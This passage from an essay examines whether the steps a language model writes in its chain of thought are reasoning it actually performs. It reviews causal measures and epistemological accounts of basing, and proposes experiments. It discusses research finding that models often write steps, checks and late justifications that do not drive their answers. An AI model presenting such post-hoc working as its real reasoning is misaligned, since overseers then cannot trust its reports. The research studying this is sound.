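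If the step can also turn a D into another answer, a different mix of runs could produce the same two probabilities. For example, 40 runs might give D either way, 40 only with the step, and 20 only without it. PN would then be 0.5 and PS would be 1. As *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes, we can in general determine only a range for PN and PS.

For a language model, where PN falls within that range can depend on the sampling procedure. Suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks D if the number is below D's probability. Using the same random number with and without the step gives the first set of runs. A more contrived sampler could pick D for numbers below 0.8 when the step is present and for numbers above 0.4 when it is absent. D's probabilities would stay the same, but this sampler would give the second set of runs, doubling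 PN without any change in how the model processed the step.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) applied these measures to language models, but for conditions in mathematical problems rather than stated steps. In its main example, *X* is whether a number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 3, and *Y* is whether it is divisible by 6. A multiple of 6 would no longer be one if it weren't divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, 134 are even and would be multiples of 6 if they were divisible by 3, so PS is about 0.5.

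González and Nori asked three models ordinary and hypothetical versions of this question and calculated both probabilities from the answers. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505. Only GPT-4 came close to both true values, and only on this problem. The test shows whether a model's answers are consistent with the relations between conditions in a problem, but a model could pass it without its answers depending on anything it had written.

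Their results also show that these estimates can be fragile. When they randomly changed 5% of the true hypothetical answers, the estimate of PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. With 20% changed, it became negative, which is impossible for a probability. Their formula divides by the share of numbers that are multiples of 6, about one in six, which multiplies small errors by about six.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the measures to stated steps. They started from chains that led to the right answer, replaced one step, and had a model rewrite the rest several times. They kept the step only if the rewritten chains failed to reach the right answer often enough. On grade-school arithmetic, this cut one model's chains from an average of 8.1 steps to about 2 without reducing accuracy. Like other tests of necessity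 alone, this one may discard a step that produced the original answer.

### A score for individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to include steps that contribute to an answer without being needed for it. Their "True-Thinking Score" uses the following variables:

- *y*\* is the answer the model gives after its complete chain.
- *s* is the step under test, and *s*′ is an altered version of it.
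- *C* is the context, meaning all the steps before *s*, and *C*′ is an altered version of that context.

To alter a step, the researchers moved its numbers up or down by one to three. If the step under test had no numbers, they deleted it. They also deleted everything after it and forced an answer. They then made two comparisons, with the question in place throughout:

necessity effect = P(*y*\* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y*\* | *C*, *s*′)

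sufficiency effect = P(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*′)

score = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

One example problem asks for the distance between the centres of the circles inside and around a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. Suppose one step calculates the two radii and the next puts them into a formula for the distance. Altering either step changes the answer, so the necessity effect is large. Now suppose a later step checks the answer by working it out again from coordinates. Altering the check makes no difference while the original calculation is intact. But if the earlier numbers are wrong, an intact check may still lead the model to the right answer, and only the sufficiency effect measures this contribution.

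This resembles holding recall at zero in the earlier two-route model, except that the researchers weaken the earlier steps and leave the question unchanged. If a model can answer from the question alone, both effects may be small even for a step it used.

The researchers support using both comparisons with experiments that changed the model's internal values. They took the average values at steps with very high scores, subtracted the average values at steps with a score of zero, and added the difference at other steps. On one set of competition problems, this made a Qwen model follow planted errors it had been ignoring. It worked in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. In two tests, the method changed 10% and 42% of answers when they chose the high-scoring steps by the necessity effect alone, and 38% and 63% when they used both effects.

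Most steps scored very low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The steps above 0.3 must contribute at least 0.028 to that average, so they supplied most of the total. The Qwen model therefore looks more like the concentrated model than the even one. Some sentences that announced a check, such as "Wait, let me recompute", scored almost zero. About 12% of the Qwen model's checks scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from a small Nemotron model.

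Zhao and colleagues conclude that models often write out steps they don't perform internally, and they emphasize the 2.3% figure. But a score of 0.7 is a strange standard. A step that is completely necessary but useless in an altered context has effects of 1 and 0, and a perfect back-up has effects of 0 and 1, so both score only 0.5. To score above 0.7, a step has to change the answer's probability by more than 0.4 whether or not the earlier steps are correct. A sentence that states the answer could do this, but a premise that works together with other premises could not.

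Deleting the later steps also lowers some scores, as it does in other corruption tests that force an immediate answer. An early step can score close to zero even if every later step builds on it.

The absolute values in the formula are also a problem, because a step that pushed the model away from its answer gets the same score as one that led to it. The researchers wanted to measure how far a model engages with a step, which doesn't depend on direction. But direction matters for basing, since a consideration against an answer isn't a reason for which the model gives that answer.

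### How influence varies with position

Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, though high scores could occur anywhere in a chain. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the position with the most influence. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin *m*. This is the difference between its raw score for the right answer and its raw score for the strongest rival, before the model turns these scores into probabilities. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

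100 × (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupt) / |*m*_clean|

They first divide every margin by a constant for each model, which they say makes models comparable. But the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out.

The researchers tested Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic, logic problems about invented categories, and closing brackets in the right order. They define the "reasoning horizon" as the position with the highest average score, excluding the first step. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and suggest that the final 15–30% could be removed.

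Going by the step counts in the paper's results table, the peak came between 63% and 100% of the way through, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fell within the stated range. On the logic problems, two of the three models peaked at the last step, so there were no later steps to remove.

The scores after the peak are also ambiguous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a step may score low because the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer. We expect this wherever answers settle abruptly partway through a chain. High scores are ambiguous because the corrupted chain is also missing its later steps. It would be better to compare the corrupted chain with a correct chain cut at the same point.

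Which steps appear most influential also depends on the method used to measure influence. For example, resampling and forced answers gave opposite rankings of plans and calculations.

One of Ye and colleagues' averages was negative. On the logic problems, Gemma got 99% of answers right but scored −52.5, so its margin for the right answer grew when a step was corrupted and the rest deleted. Changing the chain therefore affected the answer's probability, though not in the direction we would expect if the model were relying on the original step. This is the opposite of the complete causal disconnection between the chain and the answer that Ye and colleagues describe.

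### Whether reasoning comes in degrees

For the split model, we can treat each transition as either reasoning or not, and read a partial score as how often reasoning occurs. This reading could also suit a model that writes a different chain on each run, but it doesn't suit a single step in a fixed chain that raises the probability of D from 0.6 to 0.8. If the text is the same every time, the model computes the same probabilities every time, and the runs differ only in the random number that selects the answer. The step therefore has the same effect on the model in every run, including those in which the sampler picks another option, so it can't be reasoning in only some of them.

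A partial change in probability might mean that reasoning comes in degrees and that this step produced a small amount of it. But the change can also come from complete reasoning. A forecaster who sees the barometer falling might become more confident of rain, going from 60% to 80%. The forecaster's reasoning is complete, although the evidence only partly supports the conclusion. If the probability of D is something like the model's confidence, a step could change it in the same way.

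This explanation is less convincing for the Huhulian multiplication, because the product settles which option is right. A rise of only 0.2 there might mean that the model gave the written product little weight compared with its own estimate. It seems natural to say that the answer rested partly on the step. It therefore makes sense to treat basing as a matter of degree, since a belief can rest mainly on one reason and slightly on another. But it doesn't follow that the transition from each reason was only partly an inference.

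If basing can be partial, we need to know how much of it reasoning requires. On the simplest causal account, a reason only has to be part of what causes or sustains the belief, and the step from 0.6 to 0.8 would meet that condition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) presents this account as tempting but open to problems.

McCain takes a similar view of causes in general. On the account he borrows from Woodward, a cause need only change the probability distribution of its effect, as long as it does so in a regular and stable way. An experimenter could test for stability by checking whether other wordings of the step also raise the probability of D. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it would answer D whether the probability of D was 0.6 or 0.8. To count the step as a cause, we would then have to treat the probability of D as the effect, or weaken the other causes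 first.

McCain thinks that contributing to a belief is enough for something to be part of its basis in general. He adds his third condition, that the reasons must be enough together, because he wants a person's reasons to have "a causal relation of sufficient strength" to the belief. Whether our step meets this condition depends on where the initial 0.6 came from:

- Suppose it came from an internal calculation using the figures in the question. Those figures are reasons too, and together with the step they produce the 0.8 without help from anything else. The condition is met if 0.8 is enough for the model to answer D.
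- Suppose it came from a preference for the letter D. This isn't a reason, so we have to remove it, perhaps by shuffling the options. If the right option then falls behind another one, the reasons weren't enough and the condition fails.

The step has the same score in both cases. The third condition also assumes that someone either believes a thing or doesn't, so applying it to a probability requires deciding how high the probability must be to count as belief.

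The third condition seems too strict as a test of whether a transition is reasoning. Someone might find the evidence for a claim almost convincing and accept it only because they also hope it is true. McCain has good grounds to doubt that such a belief is justified, but the person has still reasoned from the evidence, though badly. A contributing cause is enough to meet the causal condition.

### Whether a cut-off could be principled

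If any contribution counted as dependence, too many steps would qualify, because almost any change to the text changes a model's probabilities slightly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, altering the numbers in a check changed the probability of the answer by about six parts in a trillion. Some minimum seems necessary, but it is hard to say how large it should be.

Statistical significance doesn't provide a minimum degree of dependence, because the minimum would vary with the number of runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06 and is clearly detectable. With 20 runs in each, the standard error is about 0.14 and the same difference could easily be noise.

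A fixed cut-off also depends on the choice of measure. The table compares our step with another that raises a probability from 0.97 to 0.99. We assume that neither step ever makes the answer less likely and that there are only two candidate answers.

| Measure | From 0.6 to 0.8 | From 0.97 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.25 | 0.02 |
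| Probability of sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| True-Thinking Score, with no effect in the altered context | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Share of the margin lost | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Liu and colleagues' necessity formula | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The first step scores higher on four measures and the second on the other two. A cut-off of 0.3 would exclude both steps on three measures, admit both on two, and admit only the first on the sixth.

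The models themselves might contain a natural boundary. Zhao and colleagues repeated their internal intervention on Nemotron, using steps from different score ranges. Steps scoring below 0.03 had a negligible effect, and above that the effect grew roughly in proportion to the score. They interpret this as an implicit decision boundary. But we would expect a steady increase if there were no boundary, and 0.03 may just be where the effect became large enough to detect.

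Yu and colleagues list the choice of threshold as one of their method's unsolved problems. A developer who only wants shorter chains can raise the threshold until accuracy starts to drop, but that wouldn't show which of the remaining steps the model reasoned from.

The most defensible way to set a minimum is to compare the effect of changing a step's content with the effect of rewording it. If rewording a step without changing its meaning typically shifts the answer's probability by 0.15, a shift of 0.2 from changing its content is weak evidence that the content mattered. If rewording typically shifts it by only 0.01, the same 0.2 is strong evidence. This comparison is a principled way to decide whether the content had an effect, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning from other ways content can affect an answer.

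No cut-off based on size alone could do that. Meaningless dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations by 30 percentage points, while our step raised the probability of D by only 20 points. A cut-off of 25 points would include the dots and exclude the step.

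## Whether steps that change nothing can be reasoning

Some stated steps seem to have no effect on the answer, so they would fall below any cut-off. A causal account of reasoning appears to exclude them, but philosophers disagree about whether a reason must have an effect, and an experiment can easily miss a step's effect.

### How common idle steps are

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for steps that models write after settling on an answer. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science. At each step they estimated whether the model had settled on the right answer and checked whether the text had stated it yet. On average, the estimate and the text did not match at about 38% of steps. The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In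 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimate had hardly changed since the previous step, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the text was written after the model had committed to an answer.

One experiment tested whether apparently idle steps matter by replacing one in each of 1,733 reasoning chains with text of the same length from another problem. The model then answered with the other steps unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be noise. Replacing a nearby step or a random one instead lowered it by about 2 points.

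PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, was an exception. Replacing an apparently idle step there lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the same change raised accuracy by 9.7 points. The near-zero average therefore combines gains and losses that cancel out. Replacing steps that weren't supposed to be idle also had only a small effect, presumably because the model could still work from the rest of the chain.

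### Estimating when an answer has settled

The *logit lens* converts values from a model's earlier layers into next-token probabilities the way the last layer does. Li and colleagues used it at the end of each step to estimate the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the answer as settled if this was above 0.3. They classed a step as apparently idle if this estimate disagreed with the text and the probability had changed by less than 0.02.

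Under that rule, a step also qualifies if the probability stays low but the text has already mentioned the right answer, which may have happened often. About 85% of the apparently idle steps came from chains in which the estimate did not settle at least two steps before the text gave the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the text tended to mention the answer first. So we can't treat 58.0% as the share of mismatches in which the model's answer was already settled.

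The estimate also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one. And it may show that a model is about to write an answer rather than that it has worked one out. In one problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out the inequality that proves a minimum value of 16 while the estimated probability of 16 was 0.00, and it rose to 1.00 only when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." Li and colleagues accept that their measure may miss knowledge of the solution in such cases.

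The opposite mistake is to dismiss steps that the model needed. On ProsQA, a planning task, the estimate of the model's answer often settled long before the text reached an answer, yet models solved almost none of these problems without a chain and over 94% with one. Unless the first step accounted for nearly all of that improvement, the early estimate doesn't represent an answer the model could have given at that point.

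In another test, the researchers cut each chain at an apparently idle step and had the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random. But they had picked the apparently idle step where the right answer was most probable, so we would expect the model to do well there even if the step had contributed something.

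### Four kinds of idle step

Steps can be idle for different reasons, and the Huhulian problem can illustrate four of them:

- A *restatement* repeats something that is already in the text, such as the sentence saying that 24% of the owners have at least four televisions.
- An *abandoned attempt* follows an idea that the model then drops. The model might add 30% and 24%, get 54%, and realise that adding makes no sense here.
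- A *passed check* tests a result and finds nothing wrong. The model might divide 7.2% by 30% and get 24% back.
- A *late justification* supports an answer on which the model had already settled. If the model had settled on D before writing anything, the multiplication would be a late justification.

Li and colleagues give an example that looks like the last kind. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters had to say which of five students had the highest average speed. The estimated probability of the right answer was 0.97 from the first step, but the model then correctly calculated all five speeds over ten more steps.

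The text alone doesn't show whether a step produced the answer or justified it afterwards. The same multiplication could do either in different runs.

### Deleting a step and altering it

Write *S*₋ᵢ for the chain without step *i*, and *S*ᵢ′ for the chain with that step changed. The step is idle under deletion if

*A*(*Q*, *S*₋ᵢ) = *A*(*Q*, *S*),

and idle under alteration if

*A*(*Q*, *S*ᵢ′) = *A*(*Q*, *S*) for every allowed change.

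Altering a step can change the answer even when deleting the step does not. If we delete the sentence that restates the 24%, the model can take the figure from the question and still answer D. But when Lanham and colleagues changed the figure to 20% and let the model continue, it answered C. Scalena and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Corrupting numbers after the commitment boundary changed some answers that had stayed the same when all the text after the boundary was deleted.

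Conversely, deleting a step may change the answer even though altering its content doesn't. This can happen when the step only lets the model do more computation before it answers, as meaningless dots sometimes do.

The replacement test by Li and colleagues alters a step, but this works more like deleting it, because a sentence about someone's running speed doesn't give the model a different figure for the share of Huhulians with four televisions. A step that seems to have no effect on the answer in this test might have one if the experimenter replaced it with a plausible false figure.

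If altering a step changes the answer, the model can use that step. The original step may have been one of two causes that were each sufficient for the answer. In that case the answer was overdetermined, and the step did have an effect. The philosophical dispute is about steps that had no effect.

### Whether a reason must have an effect

On the strict view, a step that had no effect on the answer is part of a written argument but not part of the inference that led to the answer. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies holds that inference requires only "the right kind of causal dependence" between premises and conclusion, so the thinker doesn't also have to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion. On a causal account like this, a premise that had no effect on the conclusion can't be part of the inference.

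Smithies also distinguishes a belief's basis from what triggers it. On the most natural reading of Boghossian's example, the depressive already believes that the world is full of suffering, and the thought about fun only brings this belief to mind. Similarly, a restated figure might make the model more likely to use the 24% in the question without itself being the premise that the model uses.

Under the strict view, a model may still have reasoned internally before writing a late justification. In Smithies's human parallel, someone goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain and wakes up having inferred that the friend will cancel their bike ride.

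Lehrer's example of the superstitious lawyer is meant to show that the strict view is wrong. The lawyer has a proof that his client is innocent, but he believes in the client's innocence only because of the tarot cards. If the proof gives him knowledge, and knowledge has to rest on good reasons, then a belief can rest on reasoning that doesn't cause it.

Goldman denied that the lawyer has knowledge, and Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, reports a fuller version of this reply from Robert Audi. Audi argues that the lawyer's belief is true by mere luck, because he would have believed his client was guilty if the cards had pointed the other way, and he would also have believed them if they had falsely blamed the client's wife.

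Korcz answers that we can change the story so that the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it. The luck then disappears. But this change makes the example less useful to Lehrer, because the cards are now a good reason and the lawyer could have knowledge without basing his belief on the proof.

In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter defend the example without assuming that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. They accept that he may not, since he could easily have drawn a different card, but argue that he still infers his client's innocence because he takes his belief in the evidence to be a good reason for believing it. In a simpler case they offer, brain scientists have made the evidence causally inert for a lawyer, but she still works through it carefully and recognises that it supports her client's innocence. Bondy and Carter challenge causal theorists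 to explain why the lack of an effect should matter when the inference is otherwise normal.

A causal theorist can reply that her careful work did have an effect, since it led her to believe that the evidence supports her client's innocence. She inferred that much, and the scientists prevented only the further step from the evidence to his innocence. Calling the whole process a normal inference assumes that she took the blocked step anyway.

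A model could resemble this lawyer. Suppose it picks D because it is biased toward that letter, then writes out the multiplication and judges that it supports D. On a *doxastic account* of basing, a conclusion rests on a reason if the reasoner believes that the reason supports it. So if the model has beliefs at all, its answer would rest on the multiplication.

Believing that a reason supports a conclusion doesn't seem to be enough to make the conclusion rest on that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. This doesn't make his belief in God the basis for his belief that it is raining. A prompt could similarly tell a model that every sentence in a text supports a given conclusion. One remedy is to require that the belief about support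 come from the reason and the conclusion, not from someone's say-so.

An experimenter could test a model for this by changing the multiplication to give 15.6% and asking whether the working supports D. If the model now outputs "no" but still answers D, its judgement about support depends on the working, but its answer does not.

### Reasons that would have caused the answer

Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping a link between basing and causation. On Swain's account, a belief can rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. He calls such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. As Korcz sets out the definition, an event *c* pseudo-overdetermines an event *e* if three things hold:

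1. *c* is not a cause of *e*.
2. Some other events did cause *e*.
3. If none of those other events had occurred, but *c* and *e* had both occurred anyway, then there would have been a causal chain from *c* to *e*.

To apply this to the lawyer, we remove the cards but keep the proof and his belief in his client's innocence. We also have to remove his wish to believe that the killer has been caught, because without the cards that wish would have prevented the belief. The proof would then have caused the belief, so Swain says the belief rests on the proof.

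Swain's definition keeps the belief in place because what would have happened without the cards may be irrelevant to whether the lawyer's actual belief rests on the proof. Korcz points out that, without the cards, the lawyer might have been run over by a bus before he believed anything.

An experimenter can't hold a model's answer fixed while finding out what would otherwise have caused it. The closest practical test is to block the process that actually produced D and see whether the stated steps produce D instead. A justification made after the model has reached D will often pass this test. If the model could have got D from the multiplication, Swain's account can count D as based on the multiplication, however the model actually reached it.

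Jonathan Kvanvig noticed that one unused cause can hide another. If the cards hadn't convinced the lawyer, a fortune teller he had also visited might have done so before the proof could. Korcz thinks Swain can deal with this by removing the fortune teller as well as the cards. With a model, the experimenter would have to block recall, internal calculation and any hints before testing the steps.

Joseph Tolliver's objection is harder to answer. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing back and forth. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. If the measurement hadn't caused her belief about the length, her belief about the period would have. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, when the reverse is true.

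A passed check creates the same problem. The model gets 7.2% from the 24% in the question, then divides by 30% and gets 24% back. If the question had not supplied the 24%, the division could have. But the division is not why the model accepted the 24%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swain could perhaps exclude cases that would need a further inference, such as working backwards from the period to the length. That exclusion won't cover the check, because the model has already written the further inference down.

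Korcz adds the case of a doubtful lawyer. The cards convince her that her client is innocent because of his character, and this leads her to dismiss a proof that he couldn't have obtained the weapon. Her belief plainly doesn't rest on a proof she rejects. But the cards caused her doubts, so without the cards the proof would have convinced her. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief rests on the proof.

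The same could happen with an abandoned attempt. Suppose the prompt includes a hint that the answer is D and that multiplying is the wrong method. The model multiplies, gets 7.2%, discards this working because of the hint, and answers D. Without the hint, it would have relied on the working and given the same answer. Korcz doubts that anyone can state Swain's condition so that it avoids every such case.

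### Losing a reason and gaining one

If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step seems to fail the dispositional test that Bondy describes, which is whether the believer would drop the belief on losing the reason. But when the step only restates a figure from the question, deleting it doesn't remove the reason, because the figure is still in the question. To apply the test, the experimenter would have to remove the figure from both places.

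Testing whether an answer would change without a step gives the wrong result when the answer is overdetermined. If a model uses two arguments that are each sufficient for its answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as reasoning under the test. The test also excludes a check that confirms an earlier result, because the model would still have that result if the check were removed.

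Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II* gives a more careful dispositional account with two parts. First, the thinker must have a general competence to treat considerations of one sort as reasons for conclusions of another sort. Second, this competence must be at work in the particular case, so that accepting the premise explains why the thinker accepts the conclusion. A model might usually choose the option that matches its calculations, yet on a given problem write a calculation that has no effect on its answer. Its behaviour on other problems is evidence only for the first part.

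Bondy also mentions accounts based on what people would say in defence of their beliefs. Late justifications would nearly always pass under these accounts, since a model is likely to cite its written steps. But people can be wrong about their own reasons. In Korcz's example, Wiley has seen so many pictures of roadrunners that when a blur crosses the desert road, he thinks he got a clear view of one. He would cite the clear view, but he actually believes that he saw a roadrunner because of the blur and what he has read about the birds.

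A more promising way to count some idle steps as reasoning is to separate the cause that produced a belief from the causes that sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining cause to a rope that holds up a hanging plant but needn't have put it there. Sylvan rejects the idea that only the original cause matters, because we can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones. For example, someone might believe that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he was a revolutionary, and then learn that he won the Nobel Prize. If they later see that their first argument was bad, they may go on believing he was a great poet because of the prize.

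A model could change its basis for an answer in the same way. It might settle on D because of a hint and then write the multiplication, so that D is based on the multiplication by the time it gives its final answer. The model also has to compute that final answer from the whole text, so the multiplication can help produce it even if it came too late to affect the model's earlier choice of D.

To test this, an experimenter could let the model write its working with the hint present, then delete the hint and ask for the answer. A second version would replace the working with filler of the same length. If the model answered D only when the working was there, the working could lead it to D without the hint. To find out whether the working also had this effect while the hint was present, the experimenter would need to change the model's internal record of the working.

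The table shows whether the answer rests on each kind of step, supposing that deleting the step leaves the answer unchanged.

| View | Restatement | Abandoned attempt | Passed check | Late justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only producing causes count | If the model took the figure from it | No | No | No |
| Sustaining causes count too | If the model took the figure from it | No | If the result helps to sustain the answer | If it helps to sustain the answer |
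| Belief about support is enough | Yes, if the model has that belief | No | Yes, if the model has that belief | Yes, if the model has that belief |
| Would have caused the answer (Swain) | If it would have led there | Sometimes, even though the model rejected it | If it would have led there | If it would have led there |
| Would give up the answer on losing the reason | If the answer changes when both copies go | No | No | No |

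The abandoned attempts in the table are those that provide no information about the answer. An attempt that rules out option B is different, because it gives a reason to choose one of the other options.

### Whether a passed check does anything

A check that finds no mistake should leave the answer as it was. We learn more by asking what would have happened if there had been a mistake.

Li and colleagues argue that the steps that seemed to have no effect in their study weren't real checks. They examined 1,704 of these steps in 314 chains and found that the model's favoured answer never changed during any of them. If the model had been checking its work, they say, at least some checks should have led it to revise the answer. But they included only steps where the probability of the right answer barely moved. A check that overturned the answer would usually have moved that probability a lot,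 so their selection would have excluded most revisions.

In a more direct test of checks, the researchers added a sentence to a model's finished chain announcing that it would verify each step, then let it write a second pass. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on 40 logical deduction problems, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA. So a prompted check can make answers better or worse. Some of the gains may have little to do with catching mistakes. Llama rose from 0% to 40% on multiple-choice science questions, and since guessing would beat 0%, the first pass may often have failed to produce a usable answer.

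The researchers asked for these checks. To study a check that a model writes unprompted, an experimenter could plant an error just before it. In the Huhulian chain, the multiplication could read "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.156, or 15.6%", which matches option E. The model would then write the check itself, because the original check would contradict the planted figure. If it divides 15.6% by 30%, it will get 52% and should notice that this isn't 24%.

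The experimenter would compare this with a run in which filler of the same length replaces the check, and would run both versions on the correct chain too. Two differences matter:

benefit = P(D | error, check) − P(D | error, filler)

harm = P(D | no error, filler) − P(D | no error, check)

A useful check has a large benefit and little harm, while a ritual one, which always gives the verdict "correct" whatever came before, has almost no benefit. The experimenter should also plant errors that the check couldn't reveal. If the model recovers from these as often as from errors the check could reveal, it is probably solving the problem again and not relying on the check.

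The results might differ between easy and hard questions. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered less often when a probe was highly confident throughout, so the model may write more checks when there are more errors to find.

A large benefit would show that the answer D depends on how the check turns out, even though removing the check doesn't change the answer. But this wouldn't make the check a reason for D in the original run. A night guard who would have stopped a burglar has no effect on the building if nobody tries to break in. To show that the passed check helped sustain D, the experimenter would have to weaken the model's other grounds for D and find that the check then affected the answer.

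### Idle steps inferred from earlier steps

The passed check can involve an inference even if D doesn't rest on it. The model goes from 7.2% and 30% to 24%, and then from 24% to the conclusion that its result is right. The causal condition applies to each of these transitions separately, so a step that doesn't affect the answer may still be the conclusion of an inference from earlier steps.

We can test for this by treating the idle step as the outcome. If *sⱼ* is the idle step and *sᵢ* an earlier one, then *sⱼ* depends on *sᵢ* if

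P(*sⱼ* | *Q*, do(*sᵢ*′)) ≠ P(*sⱼ* | *Q*, do(*sᵢ*)).

The predicted-answer criterion makes the test stricter. Suppose a model adds 30% and 24% to get 54%, then abandons the attempt. The experimenter can change the stated 24% to 20% and let the model write the attempt again. A model that adds the stated figures should now get 50%, even if it still drops the attempt and answers D. In the running problem, changing a student's stated distance should change the speed the model calculates for that student, even if it still names the same student as the fastest.

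Late justifications need a further test, because a model might write its working to fit an answer it has already chosen. One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests that this doesn't always happen. On a science question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout, but its written calculation reached a speed of 0.5 instead of the correct 1.58. It then noted that its result matched none of the options. If the model had been fitting its working to the answer it favoured, we would expect the calculation to reach 1.58. The result seems to have followed from the earlier steps instead, although a slip could also explain the wrong figure.

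An experimenter could test whether the answer influences the working by adding a hint favouring answer E to the Huhulian question. If the model still multiplies correctly and gets 7.2%, its working follows from the stated percentages. If it writes that 24% of 30% is 15.6%, the hint has changed the working to suit the answer.
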